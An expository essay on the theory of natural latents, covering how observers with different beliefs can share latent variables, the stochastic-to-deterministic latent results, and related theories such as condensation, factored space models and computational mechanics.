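Some readers doubted that Alice and Bob ought to have the same latent. In the original example, each output bit that Alice saw match its input would double her odds that the channel copies, so 50 matches would bring her to even odds and 60 to about a thousand to one. She would then have good reason to adopt Bob's latent, after checking only 0.006% of the positions.

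One reader compared this to a neuroscience experiment that decides between two theories of how to predict the brain's activity. The result may take few bits to describe, but researchers who learn it should reorganise their concepts. The same reader pointed out that the number of bits in an update depends on whether someone learns the result from the raw data, the full paper or the abstract. Another reader thought such jumps were to be expected, like phase changes in physics, but would be more comfortable if they were rare.

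This is a good defence of Alice and Bob, who believe different things about the channel, but it narrows the guarantee. Observers can count on sharing natural latents only if they have reached the same conclusions about how the world works, and similar data may not be enough for that.

For this reason, one commenter worried about using natural latents to specify which concepts people mean when they instruct an AI system. Another replied that an AI's training data and a person's experience probably do not differ in the way that Alice's and Bob's beliefs do. That empirical claim is plausible, but no one in the discussion offered measurements to support it.

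The reader with the neuroscience example also suggested a different kind of distance, under which two distributions are close if similar actions are best under both. It would have to reflect the effects of intervening in the world as well as what an observer expects to see. Alice and Bob would be far apart for someone who wants to send a message through the channel, but close together for someone who only pays for its electricity. Two observers who want different things could then disagree about whether they nearly agree. This is close to Davis's position that an agent's values determine its metric.

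A third suggestion was that realistic agents would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis, rather than look for one over the whole mixture. They would use a constant for the noise hypothesis and X1 for the copying hypothesis, and assign each hypothesis a probability. Alice and Bob would then have the same two latents and differ only in the probabilities. But a distribution does not determine how to split it into hypotheses. A fair coin toss, for example, has the same distribution as an even mixture of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Agents who split the same distribution differently could again find different latents.

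### Finding a latent that both can use

The match record combines the two hypotheses in a single variable. It works for both observers in the original example, where each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2^−50. The table gives the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors, in bits.

| Latent | Alice's total error | Bob's total error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9 × 10^−10 | about 1,000,000 |
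| X1 | about 1,000,000 | 9 × 10^−10 |
| Match record | 9 × 10^−14 | 9 × 10^−14 |

Alice and Bob also agree exactly about what each value of the match record implies. If the value is a string, both observables equal that string. If the value marks a mismatch, every pair of different strings is equally likely. Alice and Bob disagree only about how often each value will occur.

The mismatch in this example arises because Alice and Bob each accept any latent within a tolerance. If they minimized total error instead, both would prefer the match record to a constant or X1. But no real observer could measure a difference of a billionth of a bit, and the example doesn't show that other pairs of observers have a latent like the match record.

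In Wentworth and Lorell's repair, each observer builds a latent by redrawing each observable given the others, the method from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. Alice's latent is nearly always a pair of unrelated random strings, while Bob's is nearly always two copies of the string in X1 and X2. The information the two latents carry about the observables still differs by about a million bits. But Wentworth and Lorell calculated that if Alice and Bob are given the same value of the latent, their conclusions about the observables diverge by only about 100 bits on average.

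In July 2024 they added a general bound in terms of D, the KL divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's, and n, the number of observables. The proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the divergence over several variables into the divergence over some of them plus the average divergence over the rest given those.

1. The divergence over the observables and the latent together is D plus one term for each observable. Each term is the average divergence between the distributions from which Alice and Bob redraw that observable.
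2. D itself splits into the divergence over the other n − 1 observables and that same term. No term can therefore exceed D, so the total is at most (n + 1)D.
3. The total also splits into the divergence over the latent alone and the average divergence in what the latent's value implies about the observables. Neither part can be negative, so the second part is at most (n + 1)D.

For the channel, the bound is 3 × 50 = 150 bits, while the actual figure is about 100. With a thousand observables, the bound would be 1,001 times the original divergence. Wentworth and Lorell called the bound mediocre and suggested using only a few observables at a time. They also expected they could improve it, because the last step discards the divergence over the latent, which is typically large.

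The other weakness is that the bound is in KL divergence, which again makes a large disagreement look small. The 100-bit difference arises when the latent's value is two unrelated strings, as Alice expects. She concludes nothing about the observables from this value, but Bob would be almost certain that each observable equals one of the two strings. If the value is two identical strings, as Bob expects, both conclude that the observables equal that string. So the resampled latent means the same to both observers only for the values that Bob expects.

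Another approach is to require a latent to remain natural as the probabilities of the hypotheses change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) considers several distributions over the same observables, mixed with adjustable weights. The question behind it was what makes a marker's redness the same property as a car's. One reader interpreted this to mean that if all the cars and apples in a set of pictures are red, and a latent has to work for any mixture of cars and apples, the latent leaves out whatever is specific to either and keeps redness.

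The simplest version of the theorem requires a latent's errors to be at most ε for every choice of weights. One choice puts all the weight on a single distribution, so the errors must also be at most ε in each distribution separately. For the channel, the match record meets this requirement with ε equal to 1 bit. Its redundancy errors are largest when copying and noise are equally likely, because one string then leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the other matches it. A constant and X1 each fail by about a million bits at one of the two extremes, where the channel always copies or always produces noise.

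A second version requires the errors to be at most ε for only one choice of weights, provided that their gradient with respect to the weights is zero there. This works for redundancy, where the error in the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors in the separate distributions. A distribution with weight α therefore has a redundancy error of at most ε/α. This bound is 2ε for a weight of one half, but it is too large to be useful for a weight of 2^−50.

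A zero gradient at one point is not enough for mediation. Suppose two fair bits always match in one distribution and always differ in the other. In an even mixture they are independent, so a constant has no error. The gradient is also zero, because the dependence is at its minimum. But in each separate distribution, the constant leaves 1 bit of mutual information unexplained. The simpler version avoids this problem because it covers every choice of weights.

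Even that version depends on a list of hypotheses. If the channel might also reverse the order of the bits, the match record would usually show only that the strings differ and would leave almost all their dependence unexplained. So observers who consider different hypotheses can still choose different latents.

Another option is to define natural latents over the true distribution of the environment and treat each observer's latent as an attempt to find one. If the channel really does copy, Alice has made a mistake. This gives a clear standard of correctness, but observers cannot see the true distribution, so Alice could not know that her latent was wrong.

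### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The choice of error measure also caused problems even when observers agree completely. Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give a stronger guarantee. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors also exists.

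Their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, followed in August. They first replaced the latent with a random draw from its distribution given one observable. Once that observable is known, the other gives no further information about the new latent, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. They then looked among latents with this property for ones whose errors could not all be reduced at once, and merged any latent values that implied the same distribution for an observable. This produced a deterministic latent.

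The first stage relied on a theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), according to which the redraw can increase the redundancy error at most ninefold.

1. Replace the latent with a version that is usually blank and shows the original value only with some small probability. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.
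2. When two distributions are very similar, their KL divergence is approximately twice their squared Hellinger distance. This is an ordinary straight-line distance, with the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates.
3. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. Three steps of length √ε cover a distance of at most 3√ε, and squaring this gives 9ε.

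The proof switched to a true metric because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, but that switch was the mistake. The approximation in step 2 requires the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities to be close to 1 for every outcome. Step 1 makes the probabilities small but leaves their ratios unchanged. If one distribution gives an outcome 1,000 times the probability that the other does, the KL divergence can be more than three times the approximate value, however rare the outcome is.

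Harwood and Gillen found the mistake after about 20 hours of work on the proof, which they had hoped to improve. They had a numerical counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and further work with Lorell produced cases in which it grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases but dismissed them as rounding errors. They now thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory, and began to consider whether KL divergence was the wrong measure of error. Wentworth and Lorell had also relied on the result to claim that their 2025 paper lost no generality by considering only deterministic latents. They had to withdraw that claim, but the paper's theorems about deterministic latents did not depend on it.

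The redraw does work if the errors are measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The square root of this divergence is a metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality exactly. Each error of the new latent is then at most five times the sum of the old errors. For a while, this step worked under one measure and had a counterexample under another, and the theory had no principle for choosing between them.

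The failure of one construction does not refute the wider claim about KL errors, because a suitable deterministic latent might still exist. In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen reported that in their numerical searches the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They also came close to a proof for two observables that are each a fair bit. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, from July 2026, still treated the general case as open. It located the remaining difficulty near distributions that almost split into separate blocks, which it compared to tiny mixtures.

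The computer-checked proof of August 2026 then settled the general case for two observables with finitely many values. Its factor of 96 for the total error does not depend on how many values the observables have, so recording a measurement more finely cannot increase the factor. The result uses the original KL errors, so this part of the theory no longer needs a change of measure. A later computer-checked proof covers any number of observables, with a factor that depends on that number. All of these results concern a single distribution, so they do not cover observers like Alice and Bob, whose probabilities differ.

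The theorem has to be about the total error. In the survey about taxes and spending, where 90% of respondents give matching answers, suppose a stochastic latent shows the answer about taxes 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is about 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to about 0.005 bits. A constant has a slightly larger mediation error, 0.531 bits. If we require a deterministic latent with a mediation error of at most 0.526 bits, a constant doesn't qualify, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times the stochastic latent's. We can make this ratio as large as we like by showing the answer less often, although the constant's total error stays almost the same as the stochastic latent's.

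## Can the variables be derived instead of assumed?

Alice and Bob's guarantee covers only observables they already share, and Wentworth and Lorell take those observables as given. Four related theories might supply the observables or do without them. A theory that derived the variables from the world itself would pass the partition test. The three-bit example gives a simple check, because mixing the variables (S, A) and (S, B) can turn them into (S, A) and (A, B), which changes the natural latent from S to A.

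### Program lengths instead of probabilities

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell adapted natural latents to Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every computer program that could have produced their data and favour the short ones. This version replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. For two strings, the conditions become

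K(x1|Λ) + K(x2|Λ) ≈ K(x1,x2|Λ) and K(Λ|x1) ≈ K(Λ|x2) ≈ 0.

The first condition, mediation, is that given Λ, describing the two strings together is hardly shorter than describing them separately. The second, redundancy, is that a short program can compute Λ from either string. For example, let s, a and b be strings of 1,000 random bits that no program can compress. If x1 is s followed by a, and x2 is s followed by b, then s is a natural latent. The theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable still holds, with an extra error that grows only logarithmically with the strings' length.

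This version needs no probability distribution, so it avoids the disagreement over the million-bit channel. Whether the channel's input and output match depends only on the two strings, and Alice and Bob would find the same latent once they had both.

A reviewer pointed out that Wentworth and Lorell had given no rigorous examples, and suggested producing each string by running the same program on a different random input. The program would then be the natural latent. The reviewer was not certain that this works. It needs a further condition, because a program can contain code that never affects its output and so can't be recovered from the strings.

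The lengths also depend on the programming language. *Condensation* explains that any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a fixed number of extra bits, which matters less as the data grow. If a translator between two languages takes 10,000 bits, their users could disagree completely about a 1,000-bit latent such as s. For a million-bit latent, their measurements of the errors would differ by only a few per cent of its length. So the choice of language matters little for large concepts, but it can determine which small ones exist.

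It also weakens the invariance proof. Suppose someone scrambles the first half of x1 by taking its exclusive-or with a fixed random key of 1,000 bits. In the probabilistic version, this only renames the values of x1. In the algorithmic version, s is no longer a natural latent, because any program that recovers s from the scrambled x1 has to contain the key. Only redescriptions with short programs are harmless. Converting centimetres to inches takes a short program in any ordinary programming language, but so would the scrambling in a language with the key built in.

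Mixing still changes the natural latent. A very short program can replace the copy of s in x2 with a, and another can reverse the change. The shortest description of the whole pair stays at about 3,000 bits, but the natural latent becomes a, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either pair. Choosing the pair whose members are shortest when described separately doesn't help, because in that pair zeros would replace the second copy of s. The strings would then share nothing, and the natural latent would be a constant.

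### Condensation and the cost of answering questions

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts from a list of variables and is about how best to organise the information in them. *Condensation* compares the variables to questions that visitors ask at an information desk. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them, and the less text those notebooks contain in total, the better. *Condensation and relevance* contrasts this with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together.

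The notebooks correspond to latents, and their lengths to entropy in bits. A notebook may rely on any other notebook that has all of its tags and more, because the clerk always fetches the second notebook when fetching the first. The total length of the notebooks fetched to answer a set of questions is at least the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it achieves this minimum for every set of questions.

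*Elementary condensation* (2026) illustrates the score with an example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen independently, from cat or dog if the topic is animals and from hammer or saw if it is tools. Each word contains 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it, and the three words together contain 4. The table shows how many bits it takes to retrieve different sets of words.

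| Where the topic is stored | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| With word 1, and once for words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Once for all three words | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the last arrangement is perfect. It stores the topic in one latent tagged with all three words and the other bits in a separate latent for each word.

In a 2025 paper, Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must largely agree. For any group of variables, Alice's latents tagged with every member of the group together determine Bob's, and vice versa. The proof uses two properties of perfect condensations, which *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* sets out. Each variable alone determines every latent tagged with it, and dependence between latents comes only from latents that have all of their tags and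 more. For the group of all three words, the argument resembles the proof for natural latents.

1. Alice's latent for all three words can be recovered from word 1 alone and also from word 2 alone.
2. Bob's latents tagged with word 1 determine word 1, and those tagged with word 2 determine word 2. These two sets are independent once the latents with both tags are known. The latents with both tags are therefore a mediator, so they determine Alice's latent.
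3. Alice's latent can also be recovered from word 3. Repeating the argument with word 3 leaves only Bob's latents that are tagged with all three words, and these determine hers.

The uniqueness result for natural latents covers the special case in which a single latent contains everything the variables share. Condensation extends the result to many overlapping latents, but Alice and Bob must still start from the same variables.

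Mixing those variables changes the condensation. In the example, we can represent each word by a topic bit and a choice bit, then replace the topic bit of word 2 and that of word 3 with its exclusive-or with the topic bit of word 1. The new bits are always 0, so the topic appears only in the first variable and no latent is shared. This description also has a perfect condensation, so we can't use the score to justify preferring the original words.

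The score can rule out some descriptions. Suppose the variables are two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or. Every pair is independent, so any latent that can be determined from either of two variables alone must be a constant. Storing each bit separately then takes 3 bits for all three variables, although they contain only 2 bits of information. No perfect condensation exists for these variables, but one does if we replace the third with a constant. Searching for variables that take few bits to retrieve would therefore narrow the choice of variables but not settle it.

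*Elementary condensation* also tested the score on features extracted from the internal activity of language models, including the early model GPT-2 small. The variables were the tokens (words or word fragments) at each position in a short passage. For the first eight words of children's stories, some features saved bits by summarising several positions at once, including one that marked the phrase "once upon a time there was a". For random 12-token passages from the web, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing each position separately. The post attributes this to using positions as variables, and suggests that grammatical units such as noun phrases might work better. If so, whether a concept appears depends on how someone divides the text. The post did not test whether two good condensations of the same data agree.

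### Approximate condensation

Real data rarely allow a perfect condensation, because a single variable seldom reveals a latent. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes "almost perfect" condensations, in which a latent needs to be recoverable only from a large enough group of the variables it contributes to. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that a low retrieval cost implies the conditions on recovery and independence. The converse requires a stronger assumption about recovery.

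Two groups with the same number of variables can reveal different amounts about a latent. Suppose each variable is the colour of a point in a picture, and the latent is the rough shape of a region. A hundred scattered points reveal more about the shape than a hundred crowded together. Eisenstat therefore suggests replacing the count with a rule for when one group of variables almost contains another. For example, the rule might require every point in the second group to lie within a certain distance of a point in the first. The theorist is free to choose the rule, although Eisenstat would find it more satisfying if the choice were nearly unique. The distance rule makes the theory depend on distance in space, as the argument from locality did.

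Agreement can also be looser than a one-to-one match. In Eisenstat's example of a random walk, each step goes up or down by one with equal probability. Alice might summarise a walk of 1,000 steps by its position at step 500 and then add positions within each half, while Bob starts from different steps. If Bob's latents include the positions at steps 400 and 600, knowing them reduces the standard deviation of Alice's first latent from about 22 to about 7. Knowing the positions at steps 480 and 520 would reduce it to about 3. A few of Bob's latents can therefore nearly determine one of Alice's, even if none of them matches it individually.

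Condensation also has an algorithmic version, and *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simple form of it, in which a main program uses a list of other strings to reproduce the data. For an image of two red squares on a black background, the strings should include one for the idea of a red square and one for each particular square. Recovering a single red pixel then takes too many bits, because it requires the main program, the string for the idea of a red square and the string for the square containing that pixel. Recovering all the pixels of that square requires only the same three, which is nearly the fewest bits possible.

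The method works less well for very small pieces of information. In a random sequence of 1,000 bits of which 70% are 1s, each bit carries about 0.88 bits of information, but a separate string for it takes at least one bit. The program must either ignore the 70% pattern or combine the bits into groups, which makes individual bits harder to recover. A possible remedy described in the post is to measure strings by their probability instead of their length. Even with that change, the data arrive as items labeled by location, such as the coordinates of each pixel, and these labels supply the partition that the theory would need to derive.

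### Factoring a set of outcomes

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) addresses cases where the given variables may be the wrong ones. In an image, for instance, the data are pixels, but the causes may be the positions of objects, which are complicated functions of many pixels. The theory therefore treats a function of several variables like any other variable.

A factored space represents each possible outcome as a combination of values, one for each of several independent factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. For structural independence, it is enough that the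 variables stay independent under all small changes to one such choice. They also proved a version for independence given a third variable.

Their example uses two coins, X1 and X2, and their exclusive-or, X1 ⊕ X2. If both coins are fair, X1 is independent of X2 and also of the exclusive-or. If X2 instead lands heads 51% of the time, X1 is still independent of X2 but shares about 0.0003 bits with the exclusive-or. (Garrabrant and colleagues bias X1 instead, but X1 would then still be independent of the exclusive-or if X2 were fair.) With the coins as factors, the history of the exclusive-or contains both coins, so it is independent of X1 only because X2 happens to be fair.

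This gives a reason to treat the coins as more basic than their exclusive-or, but only for someone who already has the factors or can see what happens when the probabilities change. With two fair coins, X1 and X1 ⊕ X2 are equally good factors for the same four outcomes, and so are X2 and X1 ⊕ X2. In this theory, one variable comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's, and that order depends on the choice of factors. X2 comes before the exclusive-or if the factors are the two coins, but after it if the factors are X1 and the exclusive-or.

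Garrabrant and colleagues define when a factored space fits a distribution, but their main theorem takes the factors as given. They note that every distribution has a trivial model with one factor and may have many other models.

Mixing the observed variables does not change which factored spaces fit, because it only renames the outcomes. This is an advantage over natural latents and condensation, which start from a particular list of variables. However, the theory may allow several models and provide no way to choose between them.

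Unequal probabilities can narrow the choice of variables. If S, A and B in the three-bit example are independent and equal 1 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the eight possible states all have different probabilities, from 0.024 to 0.336. Only one way of labelling the states with three bits makes the bits independent, apart from reordering the bits or swapping 0 and 1. Someone who looked for three independent bits would therefore recover S, A and B from the distribution alone, whichever variables they started with.

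This still does not determine the natural latent. The natural latent is S if we group the bits as (S, A) and (S, B), but A if we group them as (S, A) and (A, B). Both groupings use only the recovered factors, without any exclusive-or. If each factor is its own observable, the observables are all independent and the natural latent is a constant. A theory of natural latents would need a further reason for two observables to share one factor rather than another.

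The example also depends on a small, finite set of outcomes. The theory covers only finite spaces. For continuous variables, independence alone leaves many possible sets of factors, as the earlier argument using the conditional distribution function showed.

### Splitting a sequence into past and future

Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield helped found in the 1980s, studies how much information a process must store about its past. Its central idea is the causal state. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. The causal state is therefore the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does.

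If we treat the entire past as one observable and the entire future as another, the causal state mediates between them. The past determines this state, but the future may not. Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s. After a 0 it is equally likely to print either symbol, and after a 1 it always prints 0. The machine has two causal states, because only the last symbol matters for prediction.

In the long run, the last symbol is 1 a third of the time, so the causal state contains about 0.92 bits. If the next symbol is 1, the last one must have been 0. If the next symbol is 0, which happens two thirds of the time, the last one was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and later symbols add no information about it. The future therefore shares only 0.25 bits with the past and leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the causal state, which makes that state a poor natural latent.

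We can also reverse the definition and find the smallest summary of the future sufficient to infer the past. The forward summary is the smallest mediator that the past determines, and the backward summary is the smallest that the future determines, so an exact natural latent must be equivalent to both. It can therefore exist only if the two summaries determine each other. For the machine, the forward summary is the last symbol printed and the backward summary is the next one, and neither determines the other. If a machine instead chooses a bit at random and repeats it forever, both summaries are that bit, which is an exact natural latent.

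The split between past and future has a better claim than most partitions to be a fact about the world. It also makes many redescriptions harmless, because any invertible mixture of past symbols with one another redescribes only the past, and likewise for the future.

Mixing past and future variables can still change the latent. If we record the changes between neighbouring symbols, as with the row of identical cells, the future of the machine that repeats one bit is all 0s and no longer reveals the bit. But an observer who wants to predict the original symbols has a reason to avoid this description, because the future variables alone no longer determine those symbols.

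Time does not determine the rest of the partition. A causal state summarises a whole system, so it does not separate a robin from the tree it sits in or explain why two distant robins should be grouped together. A local version assigns a state to each place and moment by comparing the events that could have influenced it with the events it could influence. But someone must first describe the system as a network of local influences, which raises the question of locality again. They must also choose which quantities to measure, and two instruments can give sequences with different causal states.

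The table compares the starting point of each theory with what it derives and the choices that remain.

| Theory | What is given | What is derived | Does mixing change the answer? | Choices that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic natural latents | Data divided into strings, and a programming language | A short description of what the strings share | Yes | The division into strings, and the language for small concepts |
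| Condensation | A list of variables and their probabilities | Latents, and the variables each helps to explain | Yes | The list of variables |
| Factored space models | A set of outcomes and its factors | Which variables are structurally independent, and which come first | No, but several models may fit | The factors, and how to group them into observables |
| Causal states | A sequence of measurements, split at the present | The smallest summary of the past that predicts the future | Only if it mixes past with future | What to measure, and how to divide the system in space |
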